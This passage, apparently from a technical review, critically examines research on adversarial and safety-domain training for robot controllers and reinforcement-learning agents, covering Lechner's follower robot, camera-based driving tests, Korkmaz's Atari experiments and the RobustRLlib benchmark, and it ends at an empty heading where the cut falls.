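$$W_j(\theta)=\max_{x\in D_j}\mathcal{L}\left(z_j,f_\theta(x)\right)$$

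Write $A(\theta)$ for the average loss that ordinary training minimizes. Safety-domain training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \left[A(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\left(W_1(\theta)+\dots+W_k(\theta)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the worst loss in each region, averaged over the regions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the regions are small neighbourhoods of the training images and the first term is left out, the formula becomes adversarial training.

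Each training step draws some examples and regions, computes both terms, and adjusts the weights to reduce their sum. Lechner (2022) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations*, that training should continue until the worst loss over all the regions falls below a threshold $\delta$. The printed algorithm has an error, however. Its loop runs while the number of passes is below a minimum *and* the worst loss is above $\delta$, so as written, it would stop at the minimum number of passes even if the network was still unsafe.

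The researchers used interval bound propagation for the laser scanner because they wanted a guarantee and not just a search for bad cases. This method sends a range of values through the network instead of one reading. For example, if a neuron computes $2a-b$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 0.2 and $b$ between 0 and 3, its value must lie between −3 and 0.4. Passing such ranges from layer to layer gives an upper and lower bound on the score of every command. If these bounds show that some permitted command always scores above every forbidden one, no input in the original input range can produce a forbidden command.

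The guarantee is sound, but the ranges are often too wide. If two neurons both equal $a$, their difference is always zero, yet the interval calculation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Training may therefore penalize the network for outputs it could never produce.

### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

An average loss doesn't show where a controller goes wrong, so Lechner and colleagues define three patterns of error, each relative to a chosen loss threshold $\eta$.

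- A *transient error* is a single input with a loss above $\eta$, while every other input within a distance $\varepsilon$ has a loss below $\eta$.
- A *systematic error* means that the loss is above $\eta$ for every input.
- A *conditional error* is a region of inputs where the average loss is above $\eta$, while the average elsewhere is below it.

How much each pattern matters depends on the machine. In Lechner's example, a car fails to detect another car in one camera frame out of 30, and the rest of the system can filter out the error. But a robot arm that misjudges the space below it as free even once may drop a heavy object. The thesis also loosens two of the definitions. A transient error can now spread over a few close neighbours, and systematic error becomes the average loss divided by the largest loss, so a value near 1 means the error is evenly spread, whatever its size.

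Conditional errors are the closest to error relocation, but they are defined for only one network. A region can have a high loss because robustness training made the network worse there or because the task is hard there for any network.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The 2021 paper contains a theorem which, according to its heading, shows that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. It states that the expected loss inside the protected regions is no higher than the expected loss outside them:

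$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\,\middle|\,x\in\bigcup_i D_i\right]\le\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\,\middle|\,x\notin\bigcup_i D_i\right]$$

The proof uses $\delta$ as an upper bound on the loss inside the regions and a lower bound on the loss outside them. Training continued until the loss inside was at most $\delta$. For the loss outside, the proof assumes that the loss on new data is at least the ordinary training loss, and claims that the ordinary training loss is at least $\delta$.

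That last claim doesn't follow. The theorem assumes only that $\delta$ is a lower bound on the *total* training loss, which includes the penalty for the protected regions, so the total can exceed $\delta$ even when the ordinary loss doesn't. Suppose $\delta=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, and half of the data lie inside the regions with a loss of 0.4 and half lie outside with a loss of 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.3. If the worst loss in each region is 0.45, the total is 0.75, which satisfies the assumption. The loss on new data is also 0.3, so the assumption about new data holds too. But the loss is higher inside the regions than outside, the opposite of what the theorem states.

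The theorem becomes true if we assume that the ordinary loss is at least $\delta$. But that is close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires the network to fit its training examples less well than it satisfies the safety requirement. The assumption is also doubtful for a network that classifies 99.7% of its training examples correctly, as one of the robot's networks did.

Even the repaired theorem would not show that safety-domain training caused any errors. Suppose an ordinary network has a loss of 0.6 inside the protected regions and 0.5 outside, and safety-domain training lowers these to 0.1 and 0.4. The second network satisfies the theorem, but it is better than the first in both places. Showing that training introduced a failure requires comparing two networks on the same inputs, and the theorem covers only how a single network's loss differs between two sets of inputs.

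The paper attempts to compare the networks in a corollary called Implication 1, which concludes that inputs where the safety-trained network has a higher expected loss than the ordinary one tend to lie just outside the protected regions. The corollary assumes that training on one input has no effect on inputs more than a distance $K$ away, which would imply that these inputs lie within $K$ of some protected region. But the printed inequality places them at least $K$ from every protected region, which contradicts both the assumption and the corollary's heading.

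Correcting the inequality leaves two problems. The claim that the damage lies outside the regions depends on Theorem 1, which compares only averages, so there could still be damage at particular inputs inside them. The paper also gives no value for $K$, so "near" could mean almost any distance. Lechner's thesis includes neither Theorem 1 nor Implication 1, and its case against adversarial training is based on the experiments.

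### A robot that follows a person

The robot has four wheels, a camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR) that measures the distance to the nearest object in 541 directions. A person switches it on with a gesture, and it follows them at a distance of about a metre until another gesture switches it off. One network recognises the gestures, and the other turns each scan into one of seven commands: stay, or move forward or backward, going straight, left or right.

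The researchers trained the follower network on 2,705 scans, with the safety requirement that it never move forward when an object was close in front. They trained one network at each of four levels of strictness. They then had the robot follow a person through seven courses and recorded a single pass or fail for each.

| Safety level | Scans that must not lead to a forward command | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Courses passed |
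|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | None | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring rays at most 0.2 m, all others at most 3 m | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One ray at most 0.2 m, all others at most 3 m | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One ray at most 0.2 m, all others at most 4 m | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network passed every course, but it was the only one that an attacker could make drive into a person. Given a constructed scan with a large object 10 cm ahead, it commanded the robot to drive forward. The level 1 to 3 networks cannot do this on the scans that the requirement covers. The thesis overstates this result when it describes them as guaranteed never to crash, because the requirement doesn't cover reversing into something or scans with an object 10 cm ahead and another ray at 5 m.

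Level 1 failed on the course around boxes and in a narrow hallway. Level 2 failed on those two and at a gate. All the failures happened while the robot was moving forward, which Lechner and colleagues take as evidence of conditional errors near the edge of the protected regions.

The definitions of the levels suggest why that edge causes trouble. If every ray in a scan reads less than 3 m and the right command is forward, shortening one front ray to 0.2 m moves the scan into a level 2 region, where forward is forbidden. The network must then change its command because of one reading in 541. In cramped surroundings, more scans probably have every reading below 3 m, so more of them are one reading away from a forbidden region. Level 3 raises the limit to 4 m, which brings still more scans this close. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits where the robot failed.

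The level 3 network had probably stopped commanding forward motion altogether, which would meet the safety requirement perfectly but make the robot useless as a follower. The seven commands are about equally common in the data, and four of them don't move the robot forward. A network that never chose a forward command and got everything else right would be correct four times in seven, or 57.1%. The level 3 network was correct on 57.3% of its training scans.

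Seven courses are too few to say much about the milder levels. If the ordinary and level 1 networks were equally good and two failures were spread at random over their 14 runs, the level 1 network would have both about 23% of the time. The same calculation gives about 10% for the three failures at level 2 and about 1 in 3,400 for the result at level 3, which is very unlikely to be luck. But each level was tested with only one trained network, and a network from another training run might have failed on different courses. Levels 1 and 2 probably introduced failures, but one run per course is too few to show that the ordinary network succeeds reliably.

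The results for the gesture network should be read with a different caution. The researchers adapted an existing image classifier using about 1,800 of their own images, then counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off in seven scenarios.

| Attack radius $\varepsilon$ in training | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on clean validation images | Gestures misread |
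|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

Misreadings rose from 2 to 18 with adversarial training, but the network with 18 wasn't robust. It classified only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, whereas always answering "idle" would have scored about 45%. The experiment therefore shows the damage from adversarial training that failed to achieve its own objective, and we can't tell from it how much damage successful training would have done.

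The 18 misreadings were spread across all seven scenarios, with one to five in each. Lechner and colleagues conclude that adversarial training causes transient errors. The spread is consistent with this conclusion, but the counts per scenario don't show whether the errors were transient, meaning that they occurred alongside correct answers on nearly identical images.

### Driving in seasons the network hadn't seen

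The follow-up includes a driving test with many more trials. A network uses an image from a car's camera to predict how sharply the road ahead curves, and this prediction determines the steering. The network was trained on recordings of a human driving in summer and winter. The researchers then tested it in a simulator built from real recordings and counted a crash whenever the car left the road. They ran 400 simulations for each combination of network and attack radius, 100 each with recordings from summer, winter, autumn and night. The summer and winter recordings were separate from those used in training, and training included no autumn or night recordings.

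Lechner's thesis has a table of crash counts from what appears to be the same experiment, without one of the training methods. The table covers the standard image network, a larger version of it, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate.

| Network | $\varepsilon$ in training | Summer | Winter | Autumn | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (0.44 million weights) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 |
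| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 78 |
| | 4 | 2 | 12 | 61 | 93 |
| | 8 | 12 | 51 | 85 | 87 |
| Larger (7.7 million) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 52 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 90 |
| | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67 | 87 |
| | 8 | 19 | 20 | 86 | 94 |
| Vision transformer (2.0 million) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| | 1 | 0 | 2 | 43 | 69 |
| | 4 | 0 | 4 | 74 | 81 |
| | 8 | 4 | 5 | 78 | 64 |

The autumn column is the clearest evidence in either study that adversarial training introduced a failure. Autumn was not in the training data, yet with ordinary training the standard network left the road only once in 100 runs. After the mildest adversarial training, it left the road 30 times. The same network didn't crash at all in summer or winter, the seasons it was trained on, so an engineer who tested it only in those seasons would have missed the failure.

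The night results are harder to interpret because even the networks with ordinary training crashed in 36 to 68 of 100 runs. Adversarial training made the standard and larger networks much worse, but the vision transformer crashed about as often after adversarial training at $\varepsilon=8$ as after ordinary training, in 64 runs compared with 68.

Crash counts vary a good deal between neighbouring settings. The vision transformer crashed 91 times in autumn at $\varepsilon=5$ and 69 times at $\varepsilon=6$, so a difference of 20 may reflect chance in training. The rise in autumn is larger than 20 for most networks, and it occurs in every network tested, including two more variants of the standard network. But for the larger network at $\varepsilon=1$, the rise from 1 to 14 could be partly due to chance.

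It is unclear why protection against tiny changes in pixels would make driving in autumn harder. A network that has learned to ignore small differences in brightness may also ignore a faint road edge, but the crash counts can't confirm this. The simulations also contained no attacks, so they measure how much adversarial training worsened the car's driving but not how much it protected the car from attacks.

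### How much does a larger network help?

A larger network should help if the failures come from a lack of capacity, and Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result consistent with this. A network can fit $n$ examples with about $n$ weights, but it needs about $nd$ weights to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. Smoothness matters because a smooth network's output doesn't change abruptly when the input changes slightly.

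In the driving test, the larger network did better than the standard one only in familiar seasons. At $\varepsilon=8$ it crashed 20 times in winter, compared with 51 for the standard network, but in autumn it crashed 86 times and the standard one 85. The two networks also differ in design, so size may not explain the whole improvement in winter. The vision transformer crashed only 5 times in winter with about a quarter as many weights as the larger network, so its design evidently mattered more than its size.

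The laser-scanner task gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers widened the same network from 0.36 to 5.7 million weights and trained each version five times. Average validation accuracy rose from 75.1% to 78.7% at level 1 and from 51.8% to 53.9% at level 3. Ordinary training reached 83% to 85%. By the rough $nd$ rule, a network would need about 1.5 million weights for 2,705 scans of 541 readings, and the two widest networks have at least twice that many. So a shortage of weights probably isn't the main problem. The very broad safety regions and the loose interval bounds are more likely causes, though the comparison doesn't separate the two.

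Lechner and colleagues set 80% validation accuracy as the minimum for acceptable performance on the robot, and no safety-trained network averaged that high. The threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from the four networks in the original experiment.

For the gesture task, the researchers collected 459 new images at a different time and place from the originals, to resemble actual use. They used the old validation images to measure accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to eight colour levels. The attacks used an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, which takes several small steps instead of one. Some networks were also trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images. The figures are averages over five training runs.

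| Network (weights) | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million) | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| | $\varepsilon=2$ | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| | $\varepsilon=8$ with AWP | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| ViT-Small (22 million) | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| | $\varepsilon=2$ | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| | $\varepsilon=8$ with AWP | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| ViT-Large (304 million) | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
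| | $\varepsilon=2$ | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| | $\varepsilon=8$ | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| | $\varepsilon=8$ with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

In these runs the researchers retrained all the layers of ResNet50, the type of network that had misread 18 gestures on the robot. The thesis reports that at $\varepsilon=2$ it then classified 98.7% of the clean validation images correctly and 96.0% of those under an attack of the same size, so the collapse in the robot experiment was avoidable. The network still did worse on the new images, where its accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 93.5% after ordinary training. As with the car, most of the harm did not show up on images that resembled the training data.

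Some of the worst entries reflect failed training rather than a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Several networks trained at $\varepsilon=8$ scored between 41% and 42% on the new images, the same as a network would score by always outputting "idle". Such a network also keeps about 44% accuracy under attack, because attacks can't change its output.

The results for ViT-Large, the largest vision transformer, are hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the accuracy lost to adversarial training still outweighs the improvements from newer methods by an order of magnitude. Trained at $\varepsilon=8$ with AWP, ViT-Large reached 88.9% accuracy on new images and 89.7% under attack, compared with 85.9% and 20.8% after ordinary training. The 3-point difference on new images is small given the variation between runs, but there is no sign of a loss. AWP alone accounted for about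 42 points of accuracy on new images and 32 points under attack.

An engineer who doesn't care about attacks would still choose the ordinary ViT-Small, which is 94.1% accurate and makes about 27 mistakes on 459 images instead of 51. That difference could be serious for a robot that changes mode after a single misread gesture. But the ordinary network fails on nearly every attacked image, so the choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage one would do. Among transformers trained with AWP at $\varepsilon=8$, accuracy on new images rose with network size, from 66.6% for the small one to 80.0% for the medium one and 88.9% for the large one, while three sizes of ResNet all stayed near 41%.

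This result is the best of 42 combinations of network and training. It comes from still images, and the researchers did not run this network on the robot. The network's robustness under attack is known only for images from the original collection and for the kind of attack used in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that such approximate attacks give little confidence in robustness when the attack in use differs from the one used in training.

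Newer robot policies are still vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five methods of learning from demonstrations and found that an attacker with full access to the network cut average task success by at least 65%. Attacks built on one network and applied to another reduced success by up to 100% on one simulated manipulation task, so keeping a policy's weights secret is not enough to protect it. The study did not test adversarial training as a defense.

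Robots trained with reinforcement learning can also get worse at their normal task when they are trained to withstand disturbances. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), a simulated hopping robot's score in normal conditions fell from 95.1 to 76.5 as training continued under increasingly frequent disturbances. A schedule that adjusted to the robot's performance made the drop smaller.

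## Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to others?

Robustness to one disturbance sometimes carries over to others. In simulated control tasks, policies trained against false sensor readings also did better when the simulated physics was altered. But in Atari games, the performance of agents trained against tiny changes to the picture collapsed under shifts in brightness that ordinarily trained agents tolerated. Both results come from reinforcement learning, unlike those for the steering and gesture networks in the previous section, and neither comes from a physical robot.

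### Training against false readings

An *observation adversary* falsifies what the policy receives. Write $s$ for the true state and $B(s)$ for the set of readings that the adversary may show in that state, such as every picture in which no pixel is off by more than a fixed amount. The adversary follows a rule $\nu$ that picks one reading $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The policy bases its action on that reading, while the physics and the reward still depend on $s$. This is the *state-adversarial* formulation, and its objective is

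$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t))$$

This objective has the same form as the worst-case objective in the first section, with all permitted rules $\nu$ as the disturbance set. Errors can compound. If a balancing robot leans forward by 1 degree and the adversary reports a backward lean of 1 degree, the policy pushes the robot further forward. At the next step, the policy has to correct a larger lean, again from a false reading.

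Searching over every possible rule is impractical, so one family of methods adds a *smoothness penalty* that discourages the policy from changing its action when the reading changes slightly. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, describes the version for video games, SA-DDQN. The agent's network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each available move $a$, and the agent plays the move with the highest value. If $a^\star$ is that move for the true picture, the penalty is

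$$\mathcal{R}=\max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^\star}\left[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^\star)\right],\ -c\right\}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network values "left" at 10 and "right" at 9 in the true picture, but the worst permitted picture changes these values to 9.4 and 9.7. The penalty is then 0.3, and training adjusts the weights to make the value of "left" higher again. Once "left" leads by at least $c$ on every permitted picture, the penalty stays at $-c$ and no longer affects training. The penalty is computed only from pictures in $B(s)$.

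Robot commands usually vary continuously, so the penalty for robots compares probability distributions over actions instead of ranking a few moves. It measures the difference between the distribution at the true reading and the distribution at the worst nearby reading, which a short gradient search tries to find.

The other approach is to train the adversary as well. ATLA alternates between training the policy and training a second reinforcement-learning agent that picks the errors. According to Chen and colleagues, this agent receives the policy's reward with the sign reversed. It can in principle choose errors that do little damage now but cause a fall a second later, whereas the smoothness penalty takes only the next action into account. A variant called ATLA-SA adds the smoothness penalty and gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps, from which it can infer a persistent error,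 such as a tilt sensor always reading too high.

### Atari agents and altered pictures

Korkmaz compared ordinarily trained agents with agents trained by either SA-DDQN or a second method, RADIAL. RADIAL uses interval bound propagation to find the range of values the agent could assign to each move when the picture changes slightly. The same technique protected the laser-scanner network in the previous section. RADIAL then penalizes overlap between the ranges of competing moves.

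To compare games with different scoring, Korkmaz measures the *impact* of a disturbance:

$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{disturbed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{min}}}$$

An impact of 0 means the agent lost no points, and an impact of 1 means its score fell to the game's minimum. Each agent's impact is relative to its own clean score, so impact doesn't show which agent scored more points.

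The ordinary agents were already fragile. Rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees reduced the average score in *BankHeist* to 2 points. In *Pong*, shifting it by two pixels along one axis and one along the other gave the worst possible score, −21. In most of the five games tested, such changes did about as much harm as specially computed attacks, and they required no knowledge of the network. The agents held up better in *TimePilot*, with impacts between 0.58 and 0.66.

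Korkmaz then applied the same changes to the adversarially trained agents in two of the games, averaging over 10 runs.

| Change to the picture | *BankHeist*, ordinary | *BankHeist*, SA-DDQN | *BankHeist*, RADIAL | *Pong*, ordinary | *Pong*, SA-DDQN | *Pong*, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
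| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures don't support the paper's main claim that ordinary training produces more robust policies. Nearly every agent collapsed under nearly every change, and in the four cases where the results differed most, the adversarially trained agent did better. SA-DDQN performed almost as well with blur in *BankHeist* as without it, while the ordinary agent lost nearly all its performance.

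But the table could hardly have shown a failure introduced by robustness training, because that requires conditions where the ordinary agent succeeds. Korkmaz reused the disturbance strengths from the tests on ordinary agents, and those strengths had already made the ordinary agents fail in both games.

A second experiment, which varied the strength of each disturbance, provides better evidence. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained agent and a negligible impact on the ordinary agent. Korkmaz reports that ordinary agents also did better than adversarially trained ones over a wide range of strengths for contrast, rotation and compression artifacts.

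The brightness result meets the definition of an introduced failure, though in a video game. When both agents saw the same pictures, the ordinary one kept its score and the adversarially trained one lost its score. It is less clear how general the result is, because the description doesn't establish whether the 10 runs were 10 separately trained agents or 10 games played by one agent.

The failure appears to have occurred just outside the disturbance set. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) reports that SA-DDQN's guarantee covers changes of up to one level per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. The brightness settings appear to use the same scale. If so, training protected the agent against a uniform shift of one level, but it collapsed at about three. The ordinary agent, which had no such protection, tolerated a shift of 20.

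### Broad shading and fine grain

Korkmaz's 2021 study looks for an explanation in the *spatial frequencies* of the picture. Any picture can be built by adding up striped patterns of different widths and strengths. The lowest frequency is a uniform grey that sets the overall brightness. Slightly higher ones are broad bands, like the shading from a lamp at one side of a room, and the highest are stripes one pixel wide, which make up sharp edges and speckle. Fourier analysis calculates how strongly each pattern is present. (These frequencies run across a picture, whereas those in Bode's integral run over time, so the waterbed theorem doesn't apply here.)

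Korkmaz took agents trained ordinarily and with SA-DDQN in *RoadRunner*, *BankHeist* and *Freeway*, and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make each agent choose a different move. The search was limited to changes of less than one level per pixel. The energy of such a change at frequency $f$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(f)=\sum_{\max\{u,v\}=f}\left|\mathcal{F}(u,v)\right|^2$$

where $\mathcal{F}(u,v)$ is the strength of the pattern with frequency $u$ in one direction and $v$ in the other. For the SA-DDQN agents, more of this energy lay at low frequencies. The study shows the shift as curves for the three games and doesn't put a number on its size. The search also found effective changes within the limit for which SA-DDQN was certified, so the protection was incomplete even inside the disturbance set.

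A shift towards low frequencies doesn't prove that the agents became more sensitive to low-frequency changes. Suppose an ordinary agent picks a different move after a fine-grained change of size 1 or a broad one of size 4, and adversarial training raises these thresholds to 10 and 5. The smallest effective change is now broad instead of fine, although the agent has become harder to mislead with either. In the abstract, Korkmaz takes the shift to indicate higher sensitivity to low frequencies, but in the main text writes only that the agents "may be more sensitive" to them. The later brightness experiment makes higher sensitivity likely, because it compares how much performance two agents lose under the same low-frequency change.

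The frequency account also fits the odd result for blur, since an agent that has learned to ignore fine detail should lose little when blurring removes it. It fits less well with RADIAL's lack of any gain under blur in *BankHeist*, or with the results for rotation and compression artifacts. Korkmaz classes both as high-frequency changes too, yet the ordinary agents coped better with them when the strength of the changes varied. Frequency probably explains part of the pattern, and the rest may depend on the training method and the game.

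Adversarial training also changed where in the picture the agents were sensitive, concentrating their sensitivity in fewer pixels. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much value the agent would lose by playing the move it then preferred. The study summarizes the resulting map of sensitivities as a ratio. Squaring that ratio gives the number of equally sensitive pixels that would produce the same concentration. This number is about 2,480 for the ordinary agent and 4 for the SA-DDQN agent in *Pong*, about 1,475 and 24 in *BankHeist*, 1,099 and 128 in *RoadRunner*, and 2,887 and 419 in *Freeway*.

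The map is much more concentrated, but that doesn't mean total sensitivity rose. The difference in concentration also depends on the measure used to make the map. When compared using the same ratio, a second map, based on how each pixel alters the probabilities of the agent's moves, was almost equally spread out for both kinds of agent.

### From games to a robot's camera

A robot that steers by camera has to handle changes in brightness whenever a cloud passes or someone switches on a light. The Atari results are a reason to test an adversarially trained camera policy against its ordinarily trained counterpart under such changes. The test needs several strengths, because both policies may fail under a strong change but differ under milder ones. The simulated car in the previous section is another reason to test, since adversarial training left it driving well in familiar seasons but made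 it leave the road in autumn.

Korkmaz's results on Atari agents don't show that a robot would fail in the same way. An Atari agent picks one of a few moves, so a small change in its estimates can switch its choice from left to right, whereas a motor command can change by a few percent and still work. Robot engineers also often randomize lighting and colour in the simulator, which Korkmaz's agents did not experience in training. An agent trained at many levels of brightness would probably not fail at the first unfamiliar one.

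The results are even less informative about robots without cameras. The TRON 1's policy receives no images, and spatial frequency has no meaning for a list of joint angles. A similar effect may occur over time, with training against rapid sensor noise leaving a policy vulnerable to slow drift or a constant offset. That would be worth testing, but experiments on games played from images can't show whether it happens.

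### Twenty algorithms under the same disturbances

Results from a single method in a few games can't show how common such losses are. Chen and colleagues made a much wider comparison with their library *RobustRLlib*, testing 23 algorithms under 273 disturbance settings, all in simulation. Six of the algorithms are standard, 15 are robust, and two are robust safe methods also designed to keep a safety cost within a limit.

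The main comparison covers 220 of these settings and 20 algorithms, 14 of them robust. Half of the settings are for *online* algorithms, which learn by acting in the simulator. Their tasks are three kinds of legged locomotion, reaching with a robot arm, navigating a maze, and driving a race car from pixels. The other half are for *offline* algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. Their tasks are the same three kinds of locomotion, opening a door with a robot hand, navigating another maze, and landing a spacecraft. Each result is an average over five training runs, with 20 attempts per run.

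They grouped the settings into four levels of severity. For the legged robots, gravity, body proportions and motor strength were each off by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. To combine tasks, they rescaled the scores:

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average result, $R_{\min}$ is usually the result of a policy that acts at random, and $R_{\max}$ is the result of a good reference policy. A score of 100 therefore means roughly expert performance.

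Scores for both the robust and the standard algorithms fell as the disturbances grew. The robust algorithms had a higher average at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the most severe. The lead may have shrunk partly because some methods trained on a narrow range of disturbances. For the legged robots, the domain-randomized algorithm DR-SAC trained on gravity, proportions and motor strength within 10% of normal, so only the mildest tests lay within its training range, and those were at the edge.

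The lead also overstates how much robustness training helped, because each robust algorithm is built on a standard one, its *base algorithm*, and some base algorithms are better than others. The appendix compares ten of the robust algorithms with their own base algorithms under the same conditions.

| Robust algorithms | How they learn | Gain over own base (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
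| ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC | Online | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| RARL, domain randomization | Online | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| ATLA | Offline | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| RSC | Offline | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | Offline | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

The gain averages about 4.1 points across these ten algorithms, while all 14 robust algorithms lead the standard group by an average of about 7.9. The comparison is rough because the two sets of algorithms aren't identical, but nearly half of the lead seems to come from the choice of base. This is clearest for the three algorithms in the last row, which beat the standard group by 9.8 points but beat IQL, the base they all share, by only 2.5.

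In the first row, ATLA and ATLA-SA train against false readings, and RSC trains against misleading correlations between parts of the scene. The 220 settings alter gravity, body proportions, motor strength, friction, engine power or wind, and in the mazes an adversary also interferes with the commands. None of the settings falsifies readings. The three algorithms still gained 5.5 points, nearly as much as those in the second row, which train on altered physics and external forces.

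Part of that gain may have causes other than the false readings. ATLA and ATLA-SA had more than twice as much training as their base, PPO, and ATLA-SA also had a memory, which PPO lacked. Either difference could help a policy cope with a weak motor. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these training methods help against disturbances they weren't designed for, but weaker evidence that the observation adversary is responsible.

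Only the offline version of RSC averaged below its own base, by a tenth of a point, and the interval around that figure includes zero. Losses could still be common, because each figure averages over several tasks and many settings, and most also combine two or three algorithms. As with negative flips, gains in some conditions can hide losses in others. An average score also doesn't show how many failures the training introduced, because a robot that walks more slowly and one that sometimes falls can lose the same number of points.

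### Does a method work best on its own target?

Chen and colleagues tested online and offline algorithms separately on one simulated hopping robot, using 22 settings to see which disturbances each algorithm handles. The settings included random and adversarial errors in the sensor readings, altered commands, weakening motors, pushes of 60 newtons and delays of up to 16 milliseconds.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance an algorithm is designed to handle doesn't reliably predict where it will be strongest. DR-SAC, which trains on altered physics, did best under altered physics and also under delayed execution. ATLA-SA did best under false readings, which it trains on, and also under altered commands. Among offline algorithms, the best performer varied with the kind of disturbance.

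That conclusion needs a qualification for the online algorithms. Both leaders came first against the disturbance they targeted and also in another test, so the target indicated reasonably well which algorithm would come first. It indicated the rest of the ranking poorly, since plain ATLA has the same target as ATLA-SA, and RARL has the same target as DR-SAC. These results all come from one hopping robot, and the researchers note that the ranking depends on the task and the form of each disturbance.

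Protection against disturbed readings unsurprisingly carries over to disturbed commands. A wrong command puts the robot in a slightly unexpected state, and a policy trained with a smoothness penalty responds to that state much as it would have responded to the intended one. ATLA-SA's memory may also help it detect that the robot isn't moving as commanded. The benchmark doesn't test either explanation.

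Combined disturbances were much harder. Chen and colleagues took the strongest online and offline robust algorithms, ATLA-SA and RORL, and applied several disturbances at once to the hopping robot and to an arm that pushes an object. Both algorithms scored less than half of what they did without disturbances. Altered physics lowered scores the most in both tasks. On the hopping robot, a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) was enough on its own to cut the score by about two thirds. The combined test included no standard algorithms, so it shows the limits of robustness training but doesn't show that such training made anything worse. The earlier *Robust Gymnasium* benchmark also found significant deficiencies in both standard and robust algorithms.

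### The drawer that opened too roughly

A policy can also complete its task under every disturbance yet exceed a limit that the task score doesn't measure. In another simulated test, Chen and colleagues had a robot arm pull open a drawer under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, including slippery handles, a heavier cabinet and delayed commands. An attempt succeeded if the drawer opened by more than 0.30 m. Separately, they added up a penalty for straining the arm's joints against their limits and checked whether the total stayed within a maximum of 20 per attempt.

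A policy trained with domain randomization and one trained with SPiDR, a robust safe method, both opened the drawer in 99.6% of attempts. Despite the same success rate, the domain-randomized policy never stayed within the budget, while the SPiDR policy did so in 84% of attempts.

This is a serious shortcoming, but the evidence doesn't show that robustness training introduced it. That would require ordinary PPO to have stayed reliably within the budget, which the written results don't establish. Chen and colleagues state that only the robust safe methods kept both performance and safety high on the drawer task and on a second task with a humanoid robot, so ordinary PPO may have strained the joints just as badly.

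Another explanation, simpler than randomization, is that only SPiDR was trained with a joint budget, while ordinary PPO and the randomized policy were not. The gap between 0% and 84% therefore combines the effect of setting a limit with the effect of SPiDR's method for staying within it under uncertain physics.

*SPiDR* (2025) separates these two effects in a simulated task where a moving cart balances a pole. Every policy was trained with a safety limit. With domain randomization alone, the policy still broke the limit. Adding a large enough penalty for uncertainty about safety kept the policy within the limit but slightly reduced its performance. So including a limit in randomized training may not be enough. But this experiment, too, lacks a policy trained without randomization, so it can't show that randomization caused the violation.

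On the humanoid, policies that performed well under most disturbances could also still fail under a particular one. When their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of attempts.

### Robots that follow written instructions

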